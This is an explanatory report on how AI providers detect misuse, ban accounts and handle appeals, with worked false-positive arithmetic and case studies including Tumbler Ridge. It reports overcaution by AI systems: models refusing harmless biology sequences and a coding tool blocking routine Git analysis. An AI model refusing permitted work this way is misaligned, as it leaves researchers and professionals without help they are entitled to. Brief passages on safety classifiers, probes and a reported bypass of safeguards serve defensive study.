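# Wrongful Account Bans by AI Providers: Error Rates, Notice, Appeals and Access to Data

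## How AI providers detect violations, close accounts and hear appeals

Providers of large AI models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), close the accounts of users who break their rules. An account ban ends a user's or an organisation's access, and providers also call it termination, deactivation or disabling. A suspension removes access temporarily or while the provider investigates. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting*, the page where it publishes its enforcement figures.

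A wrongful ban, or false positive, happens when a provider closes an account under a rule that the account did not break. A missed violation, or false negative, happens when an account breaks the rules and the provider takes no action. Both errors happen, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Our Approach to User Safety* that its detection tools "may make mistakes through false positives or false negatives".

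In law, "due process" is the fair procedure that a state owes to the people it acts against. Applied to a private company, it means that users can learn the rules, the company tells them of a decision and gives reasons, they can reply, and someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews it.

### Grounds for a ban

Whether a ban is wrongful depends on the rule behind it, and the rules cover much more than dangerous use. OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts starts with content most people would expect to be banned: violence and self-harm, scams, hate and child exploitation. Providers handle child sexual abuse material differently because they also report it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material. Google writes in *Your account is disabled* that it may also report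 child exploitation to the police. A user banned by mistake on this ground may therefore be reported to the authorities as well.

Providers also close accounts for reasons that have little to do with harm. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to be at least 18 and to use Claude only in supported countries, and they prohibit sharing a login or running the consumer service through a script. OpenAI may deactivate an account if its owner doesn't complete an identity or age check, which customers in Italy have 60 days to finish. Country limits are a partial exception, because some stem from export and sanctions law.

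Providers can also ban an account because it is linked to another account, held by the same person or someone else, so one wrong decision can affect several accounts. Google may close the account of anyone under sanctions and "any affiliated accounts". When OpenAI bans someone for planning violence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

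Some bans are meant to stop customers from getting around a provider's prices. In February 2026 Google blocked paying developers who had connected Gemini and Antigravity, its coding tool, to outside software. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that the developers replied that the terms did not explicitly forbid this. The article compares the case to Anthropic's earlier action against customers who used workarounds to get more out of a subscription than the same money would buy at official developer rates.

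Providers rarely separate the grounds for bans when they publish numbers. Anthropic's single total covers breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its list of supported regions. OpenAI sorts its European figures by type of violation, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that "suspension" includes warnings, so its suspension counts include people who never lost access. Outsiders can't tell from such totals how many bans stopped something dangerous.

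The mix of reasons for bans also matters for individuals, because people can lose accounts without being suspected of harm. If age-check software mistakes an adult for a child, the resulting ban is wrongful. A ban for sharing a password with a spouse is not wrongful, because the user did break the rules, even though they endangered no one.

### From the first flag to a human reviewer

Suppose a freelance security tester with a paid Claude plan asks for code that exploits a flaw in a client's web server. The client has agreed to the test, but the tester doesn't mention this in the request. A criminal could send an identical request.

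The request first goes through a classifier, a model that scores text, images or behaviour for signs of a given violation. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, either instructed or specially trained for the job. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI similarly uses classifiers and reasoning models, along with blocklists.

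For images, the provider also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with a database of fingerprints from known abuse images. This method finds only material that someone has already catalogued, so Anthropic and OpenAI add classifiers for new images. Of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. A classifier's result calls for more caution than a hash match because it is a guess about a picture that nobody has reviewed. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, a human moderator examines what the classifiers pick up before OpenAI reports it. The report covers most of 2024 and was required by the EU Digital Services Act (DSA), the law that governs online intermediaries.

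A third group of signals comes from the account as a whole. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an influence campaign whose individual messages look harmless. It also compares an account's activity with typical usage, looks for sudden spikes, and checks its own records against outside reports of threats. It has separate defences against fraudulent sign-ups. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from the Gemini API, which developers' programs use to call the model, for 55 days to look for violations.

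The tester's account may now carry one or more flags. The next step depends on whether a person reviews it, and the companies are vague about this. Anthropic describes "a combination of automated systems and human review" without specifying when a person gets involved or for which grounds. Google says that authorised employees "may" assess content that its systems have flagged in the Gemini API, and may confirm or correct the classification.

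OpenAI has described human review more fully than the other two, but its wording has changed. In its report for 2024, it wrote that violations that could lead to termination were "typically a result of manual review by human agents", and that a human agent reviewed appeals. But an automated system counted each account's violations and sent warnings, and OpenAI listed closing accounts for repeated misuse among its automated actions. People probably judged each violation, while software kept the count.

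In its 2025 cover letter, OpenAI made neither statement and wrote only that human oversight and safeguards supplement its automated systems. The letter's brevity is weak evidence that OpenAI's practice changed, because the company files its detailed entries in the standard templates that the letter accompanies.

Two OpenAI documents from 2026 differ somewhat on human review. The April statement on community safety, which deals mainly with violence, says without qualification that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI updated in May and which covers all violations, says "Our team may review flagged content". On appeals, OpenAI wrote in April that it reviews them "to confirm the outcome", and in May that it "may reassess". Neither document specifies a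 human reviewer for appeals. OpenAI comes closer on its help page about deactivation, where it promises that "our team" will review the request. OpenAI may well still do everything it described for 2024, but its general public pages no longer commit it to having a person decide each appeal.

### Warning, ban and notice

A flag does not always lead to a ban. OpenAI writes in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it will typically warn the user or block the model's answer, and that it bans users for egregious behaviour "in a very limited set of circumstances". Google lists escalating steps for the Gemini API: an email to understand what the developer is doing, limits on usage, a temporary suspension, and closure "as a last resort, and for serious violations". It does not promise to go through every step in turn. Anthropic can add instructions that steer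 Claude's answer, stop the answer, send a warning or, "in severe cases", terminate the account.

Anthropic warns business customers when violations across their entire API account reach certain thresholds. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude can presumably reach a threshold because of its own customers' prompts. Anthropic may also put an organisation "on hold" because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing then see a notice when they log in and can click a button to request a review.

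Anthropic's contract gives it more freedom than these descriptions suggest. The company may suspend or terminate access at any time and without notice if it believes that the user has breached the terms. A wrongful ban can therefore comply with the contract, as long as Anthropic believed there was a breach. Anthropic gives no refund when it ends a subscription for a breach, but if it ends one for another reason, it refunds the unused part of a plan bought through its website. It firmly promises a prior warning only in *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude*, and only to users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content or file manifestly unfounded complaints.

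Google commits to more. Its general terms provide for advance notice "when reasonably possible", a description of the reason and a chance to clarify and fix the problem, according to the text preserved by ConductAtlas, a website that records clauses from companies' contracts. A user whose whole Google Account is closed should see an explanation at the next sign-in.

The explanation can be vague, though. One developer lost access to Gemini's command-line tool "for violation of Terms of Service", according to the message quoted in *Appeal of Term violation*, a post on Google's developer forum. The message invited an appeal but did not specify which term had been violated. The developer guessed that a third-party tool was the cause and based the appeal on that guess.

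### Appeals

The table sets out what each company has put in writing for users of its consumer accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior warning | Sends warnings, but may terminate without notice | For certain violations | Advance notice when reasonably possible |
| Stated reason | No commitment | May give details and reasons | Explanation at sign-in |
| Appeal route | Form, after logging in to the banned account | Link in the notice, web form or email | "Start Appeal" button after sign-in |
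| Human reviewer | Safeguards team "can further investigate" | "Our team" reviews; explicit mention of a person only in the report for 2024 | Explicit only for a second appeal, for some violations |
| Time limit for a reply | None | None; "as promptly as possible" | None |

On paper, Google offers the most, mainly because it promises to give a reason. For some violations, it considers at most two appeals and mentions a human reviewer only for the second, which the user must support with more information. A user who gives up after the first refusal may therefore never have had a person review the case. Google also tells users in the EU that they may have other ways to resolve a dispute.

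Not giving a reason for a ban harms an appeal most, because each ground calls for different evidence. A passport can prove a user's age, a signed contract might clear the security tester, and proof of residence might help someone whom Anthropic has placed in the wrong country. A user who knows only that the account broke "the terms" has to send everything or guess. OpenAI asks for user and organisation numbers, any relevant context, the dates of a suspected break-in, and card details if there were charges that the user does not recognise. That list suits someone whose account was hijacked but offers little guidance to someone whose activity was misread by a classifier.

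None of the three providers sets a deadline for answering an ordinary account appeal. Anthropic tells users that replies are currently slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. A stated deadline would not necessarily solve this. A customer of Google Cloud, which serves businesses, reported in *Gemini Access Blocked for "Policy Violation"* that they were promised a reply within two business days on the appeal form but had received none after two weeks. This is one person's account, and it shows only that Google can miss its target.

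Users, by contrast, can face deadlines. In *Help with age verification*, a May 2026 post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused a Claude account on suspicion that its owner was a child. The age check did not recognise the user's face, and the link to it would expire after 28 days, after which the user could not appeal.

Losing an appeal does not always mean losing the data, since all three companies allow at least some banned users to export it.

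### Narrower measures

A ban blocks every use of a service, both good and bad. Providers have several less restrictive tools, but each has drawbacks.

The narrowest measure is to refuse a single request. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, describes two categories of blocked requests: activities with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both defenders and attackers do. The tester's request would probably fall into the second category, so it would be refused but the tester would keep the account.

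But a criminal could also reword a refused request and try again. Anthropic advises honest users to edit the message, add context about their purpose or continue with an older model that has different safeguards, in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, which covers a filter that also catches some harmless biology. Because a refusal inconveniences the user so little, a provider can refuse more often, and harmless work gets caught. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reported that Claude's coding tool refused to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a standard program for tracking changes to code.

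Unlike a ban, a smaller measure may go unnoticed by the user. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Fortune).

Anthropic may also temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and restore the normal setting after a period with few or no violations. These users keep their accounts and don't need to appeal to have the setting lifted. However, a more sensitive filter blocks more innocent requests, so a person flagged by mistake as a repeat violator will then trigger more false alarms.

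Providers can also disable one service and leave the rest available. OpenAI's report for 2024 mentions disabling a single service after repeated misuse of it. Anthropic built a way to disable Claude's computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse. The choice matters most at Google, where one account may hold a person's email, files and photographs. Google may bar a user from one product or from all of them, and for serious violations of the Gemini API rules it may close access to "other Google services". The drawback of disabling only one service is that someone with bad intentions can still use the others.

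Adults mistaken for minors face a narrower restriction at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI estimates users' ages and moves those it believes are minors to a restricted teen version of ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* that an adult moved there by mistake keeps a working account and can leave the teen version by verifying their age. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, so the same mistake shuts an adult out completely. Anthropic cannot always correct the mistake, because in some US states the app store supplies the user's age. According to *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Anthropic cannot change that information and sends users to the store's support staff.

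Identity checks are a step between a warning and a ban. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced them in spring 2026 for what the company called a small number of cases of suspicious activity. The news article *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) reported that the company said in June that a new section of its privacy policy would let people appeal a flag for possible fraud instead of facing an outright ban. This is an improvement for people wrongly flagged for fraud, because they can now show who they are.

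Identity checks require users to give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original government document with a photograph, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to decide an appeal. Photocopies, digital driving licences and temporary paper documents are not accepted, so people without a current physical ID have difficulty, although those who fail can ask Anthropic for help. OpenAI also asks some users for identification, and writes in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions. An identity check can confirm who a security tester is, but not that a client agreed to the test.

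Providers can try to answer that harder question in advance by vetting users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals prove who they are and what they do, and Anthropic then relaxes its cyber safeguards for them. The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and writing attack code. Only organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though reviews currently take longer. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

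Freelance testers cannot get approval under this scheme to break into a client's server, because that work requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. Work for clients also needs a separate approval. A small firm without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability has to show a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted test report. These conditions are reasonable if the aim is to keep attackers out, but they favour established firms over newcomers and people who work alone.

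Approved users give up some privacy and can still be banned. Anthropic requires most of them to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and it warns that some permitted work will still be blocked. Its usage policy applies in full at every tier, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days.

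The programme also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards for research biology are the same in every tier, so approval would not help a biologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering the filters.

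## Why screening for rare misuse flags many innocent users

A provider that screens for a rare kind of misuse can flag many more innocent accounts than guilty ones, even if its classifier is almost always right. There are so many more innocent accounts that wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them affects a lot of people. Doctors face the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease.

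### How a small error rate leads to mostly wrong flags

Three quantities determine how far a provider can trust a flag. The base rate, b, is the share of all accounts that break the rule in question. The detection rate, d, is the share of those accounts that the system flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Correct flags then make up bd of all accounts and wrong flags make up (1 − b)f. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore:

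precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 belongs to someone who misuses it. The provider's classifier catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative and don't describe any real company.) The classifier correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 misused accounts and wrongly flags about 100,000 of the 99.99 million innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are misused, is 9,000 out of roughly 109,000, or about 8%.

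A flagged user is therefore very probably innocent, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand. Even if it caught every misused account, precision would rise only to 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about one innocent account in 11,000.

The base rate matters just as much. If 1 account in 100 broke the rule, the same classifier would have a precision of about 90%. A tool that works well against fake sign-ups, which can arrive in bulk, may therefore work badly against rarer misuse such as weapons development.

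Human review can greatly reduce wrongful bans. Suppose reviewers check every flag, clear 95% of the innocent users and uphold the flag for 90% of the guilty ones. The provider then bans 8,100 guilty users and about 5,000 innocent ones, and precision rises to about 62%. The reviewers let 900 guilty users go, in addition to the 1,000 that the classifier missed. At ten minutes a case, they would need about 18,000 hours.

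The 95% figure is the shakiest assumption because it requires reviewers to see something the classifier did not. A reviewer who reads only the freelance security tester's conversation would not know that the client had given permission, so would have little reason to clear the tester. If reviewers cleared only half of the innocent users, the provider would ban about 50,000 of them, and precision would be 14%.

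Providers also use one automated system to check another's flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a small model that reads the main model's internal activity, monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. When Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. The researchers also found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's. But both work from the same conversation, so neither can take into account a contract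 that the user never mentioned.

### Repeated screening and who it affects

Classifiers check individual conversations, and one account may contain thousands. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 100,000, the chance that a user gets at least one false flag in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n. That is about 0.05% for a user with 50 conversations and about 5% for a user with 5,000.

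This calculation assumes that every conversation has the same chance of a false flag, whatever happened in the others. In practice, false flags cluster among certain users. A toxicologist may trigger the same classifier for the same reason every week, while most people never trigger it. For a given average error rate, clustering means that fewer people get a false flag, but some of them get many.

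A provider might try to avoid wrongful bans by banning users only after three flags. If errors were independent, an innocent user with 5,000 conversations would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching three. But if the user's profession raises the rate to one false flag per 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 88%. Waiting for several flags protects people from random errors, but it does little for those whose ordinary work looks like misuse, because their records look like those of persistent offenders.

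OpenAI already considers the number of flags when it applies measures short of a ban. If an account recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flag as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, its coding tool, can trigger these checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI goes further after repeated flags and sends all of a user's Codex requests to a less capable model until the user gets verified or the restriction lapses.

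The companies acknowledge that professionals are more likely to be flagged. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns that the company's monitoring may affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI adjusts it. Anthropic blocks high-risk security tasks in Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and describes these tasks as "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals".

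Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how often classifiers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrongly flagged different kinds of harmless prompts. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, 6.71% of short security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and 11.48% of longer conversations about security. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same task, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.09% of the short security questions. A provider that compared the two only on ordinary prompts would have preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it wrongly flagged about twice as many of the short security questions.

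Attackers also ask security questions, so misuse is probably more common among people who ask them, and a flag in this group is not necessarily less reliable than one elsewhere. Innocent people in the group are still much more likely to be flagged than other innocent users.

Biology has a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models would screen 200 biological sequences for danger, which is itself safety work. Half the sequences stood in for toxins and half were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The models themselves refused, and nobody lost an account. In another test, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

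Classifiers also check text that heavy users did not write themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page can therefore trigger a check because of text someone else wrote. Long inputs can also raise a classifier's false positive rate. One design that Kramár and colleagues rejected wrongly flagged 1.88% of short ordinary prompts but 43.97% of very long ones.

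Linking accounts can spread one wrongful ban to others, though providers have good reasons to do it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how competitors extract a model's abilities through thousands of fake accounts, and judging each of those separately would make little sense. But the evidence against a linked account is weaker than the evidence against the first account banned. Suppose the first ban has a 62% chance of being right, as in the example with human review, and 80% of links connect accounts with the same owner. The linked account then has only about a 49% chance of belonging to a guilty user.

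The risk also grows with the size of the group. At the error rate of one in 100,000 used above, if ten colleagues each have 5,000 conversations, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is falsely flagged. If a provider closed the whole group's accounts after a single flag, all ten would face that risk. This rule is extreme, but it shows why a provider needs separate evidence for a link between accounts.

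### Published error rates

Companies have published several rates for their misuse classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the type of filter that Cunningham and colleagues later improved, reported that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude's free and paid users, or about 19 more refusals. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

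| Source | Published rate | What it counts | Which flags it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Conversations | All added refusals in a random sample |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% | Queries | All flags, right or wrong |
| Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% on ordinary prompts, 6.71% on security questions | Test prompts | False flags only |
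| Anthropic, on Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions | All triggers, right or wrong |

None of these four rates measures the share of innocent users who get banned, because none of them counts accounts. If all the flags Cunningham and colleagues counted, 0.05% of queries, were wrong and fell at random, a person who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. The true share of users with a false flag is probably much lower, because some flags are correct and the wrong ones cluster on the same users. The share who lose their accounts should be lower still if the provider reviews flags or waits for several before banning someone.

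Anthropic's 5% figure includes correct triggers, so it is not a false positive rate, although a practitioner quoted in the trade publication SecurityBrief called it one. The practitioner also said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. Both figures could be right, because the 5% is an average over all kinds of users and the rate for security professionals could be much higher.

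Comparisons over time are difficult too, because they depend on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, a fall of almost nine-tenths. The new system flags only about a third less than their own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%. Its larger gains were in reducing computation and resisting attacks.

Anthropic's more recent figures are relative, so they don't show how likely an innocent user is to be flagged. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards in Claude's coding tool, partly because the rules now allow users to look for software vulnerabilities with the model. Anthropic adds that Fable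 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic evidently tracks false positives by category. It charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in biology, extracting a model's abilities, and developing advanced language models. Anthropic says these categories, which do not include cybersecurity, had the lowest false positive rates in September 2026, though it does not give the rates alongside that claim.

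### How sure a provider should be before it bans

Some false positives are deliberate. The provider chooses how high a classifier's score must be before it acts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

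Whether such a trade is worth making depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of a wrongful ban, H the harm that a guilty account would do, and e the share of that harm that a ban averts. Let p be the probability that the account is guilty. A ban then averts harm of p × eH on average and imposes a cost of (1 − p) × C on average. The first is larger than the second when:

p > C / (C + eH)

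Suppose the misuse is nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, so C = 1 and H = 9. If a ban prevents all of the harm, the provider should ban when the probability of guilt is above 10%. If a ban prevents only a fifth of the harm, because most guilty users come back or go elsewhere, the threshold rises to about 36%.

In the first worked example, a user flagged by the automated system had an 8% chance of being guilty, so banning users on the flag alone would do more harm than good even under the more favourable assumption. After human review the chance was 62%, which is above both thresholds. But that figure is an average, and the provider should still not ban any user whose own chance of guilt is below the threshold.

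Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used to set their cut-off. A given rise in the rate of false flags on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the same rise in missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the same rise in false flags on harmless security questions. They wanted almost no false flags on ordinary prompts but accepted occasional ones on security questions. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts are far more common, a false flag on one security researcher does not count for a twenty-fifth of a false flag on anyone else. The weights still favour a cut-off that produces more errors for professionals, which seems reasonable if a flag leads to one refused prompt but is harder to defend if repeated flags lead to a ban.

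#### Catastrophic harms

The formula appears to support banning people on very weak suspicion when the possible harm is enormous. If H is a million times C and a ban averts all of the harm, the threshold is about one in a million. OpenAI takes a similarly precautionary position on safeguards in general in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company does not think it acceptable to wait and see whether a biological threat materialises before deciding how much protection is enough.

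Taken literally, this argument means the provider in the worked example should ban all 100 million users. Before any screening, 1 account in 10,000 is guilty, which is already above the threshold. Part of the mistake is using the worst case for H, which should be the average harm from a guilty account. Most people who ask a forbidden question about a pathogen could not build a weapon. If only one guilty account in 100,000 would lead to the catastrophe, H falls from a million to 10, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

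C may also be too low. Anthropic points out that researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Wrongly banning such a researcher could reduce the public's protection against disease, as well as harm the researcher.

Another reply is that bans avert little harm, since a determined attacker can open a new account. If H is enormous, this reply succeeds only if bans avert almost none. With H at a million, lowering e from 1 to 0.2 raises the threshold only from one in a million to one in 200,000.

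The better reply is that the provider can often use a narrower measure. Suppose that refusing the dangerous requests averts a share m of the harm and costs an innocent user c. The provider should then ban, instead of merely refusing, only when:

p > (C − c) / ((C − c) + (e − m)H)

Suppose again that C = 1 and H = 9, and that a ban averts 90% of the harm from misuse. A ban is then better than doing nothing if the probability of misuse exceeds 11%. Now suppose that refusals avert 80% of the harm from misuse, and that the harm they do to an innocent user is only 0.05. Refusals are better than doing nothing above 0.7%, but a ban is better than refusals only above about 51%. If refusals avert as much harm as a ban does, no probability of misuse justifies the ban, however large H is.

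Anthropic's treatment of biology in Fable 5 fits this reasoning. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch and expected many false positives, because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Users who triggered the block still got an answer from a less capable model and kept their accounts, so Anthropic was using the risk of catastrophe to justify a minor restriction on a great many people.

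However, if H is a million and a ban prevents even a tenth more of the harm than refusals do, the threshold drops back to about 1 in 100,000. The disagreement is therefore about whether a ban prevents any further harm when the provider already refuses the dangerous requests.

Banning accounts may add some protection against people who keep trying to get around a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack their filter for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. The testers found one serious way through, which took 30 hours to discover. An attacker who needs that many attempts gives the provider time to notice and close the account. Repeated attempts to defeat a filter are also much better evidence of guilt than a question about a virus, so a provider that bans people for them should make fewer mistakes. The ban achieves less if the attacker can easily open a new account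 or switch to another company's model.

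## What closing an account prevents

A ban ends the use of only one account, so how much harm it prevents depends on whether the banned person gives up, opens another account or moves to another company's model. Providers see only part of this and publish very little of what they see.

### What threat reports leave unmeasured

The main public evidence of what bans do to organised groups comes from threat reports in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe misuse they found and acted on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams, hacking and covert influence operations.

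The 2026 cases are similar. In February OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), their users translated and wrote posts for Rybar's own channels and apparently for X and Telegram accounts not openly connected to it. OpenAI also banned romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

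These operators lost a tool for writing, translating and coding. OpenAI said in 2025 that such groups "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. Losing ChatGPT therefore probably slows a scam network, but the network keeps its staff, websites and social media accounts.

Some of the benefit comes from other steps the provider takes, such as warning victims. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over about ten days, and it alerted the affected organisations and the authorities. The warning probably mattered more than the ban to the few organisations the group had already broken into, because an intruder can use stolen passwords without Claude.

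Watching an account can also produce evidence. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2025 that an Iranian group had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server. Google used the information to disrupt the wider campaign. If Google had closed the account at the first flag, it might never have seen the script.

None of the three companies reports how many banned operators came back, changed provider or stopped, and OpenAI cannot tell an operator who returns unnoticed from one who has given up. Individual cases show that some do come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's February summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that operators may use different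 models at different stages of their work.

The number of bans doesn't measure what they prevent. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million closures counts accounts rather than people, so a person who returns three times and loses each account adds four to it. A provider could publish the share of banned users it catches again within 90 days, which would give a minimum for the share who return. It could also compare accounts that scored just above its threshold for a ban with accounts that scored just below, since the two groups should be nearly alike. Neither method would measure what people do on other services.

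### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best-documented case of someone continuing to use a chatbot after a ban comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived there. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

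OpenAI has confirmed that its staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). People suing the company allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). The provincial government alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected its review team's advice. No court has ruled on these claims.

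On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary confirmed that OpenAI found a second account after the shooter's name became public, and that it gave the account to the police. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the system had not detected her.

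Most of what is known about the second account's contents comes from one journalist, Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones, who reviewed large parts of the shooter's chat history. According to the summary of his findings in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the shooter told ChatGPT about the first ban, kept discussing violence and was still using the chatbot on the day of the attack. ChatGPT refused some requests and answered others. OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

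The ban may even have made it harder for OpenAI to monitor the shooter, whom its reviewers had already examined for signs of violence. A new account has no record of earlier violations unless the provider links it to the old one.

O'Leary's letter, sent 16 days after the killings, said that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a person planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, so some of the changes predated the shooting.

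OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

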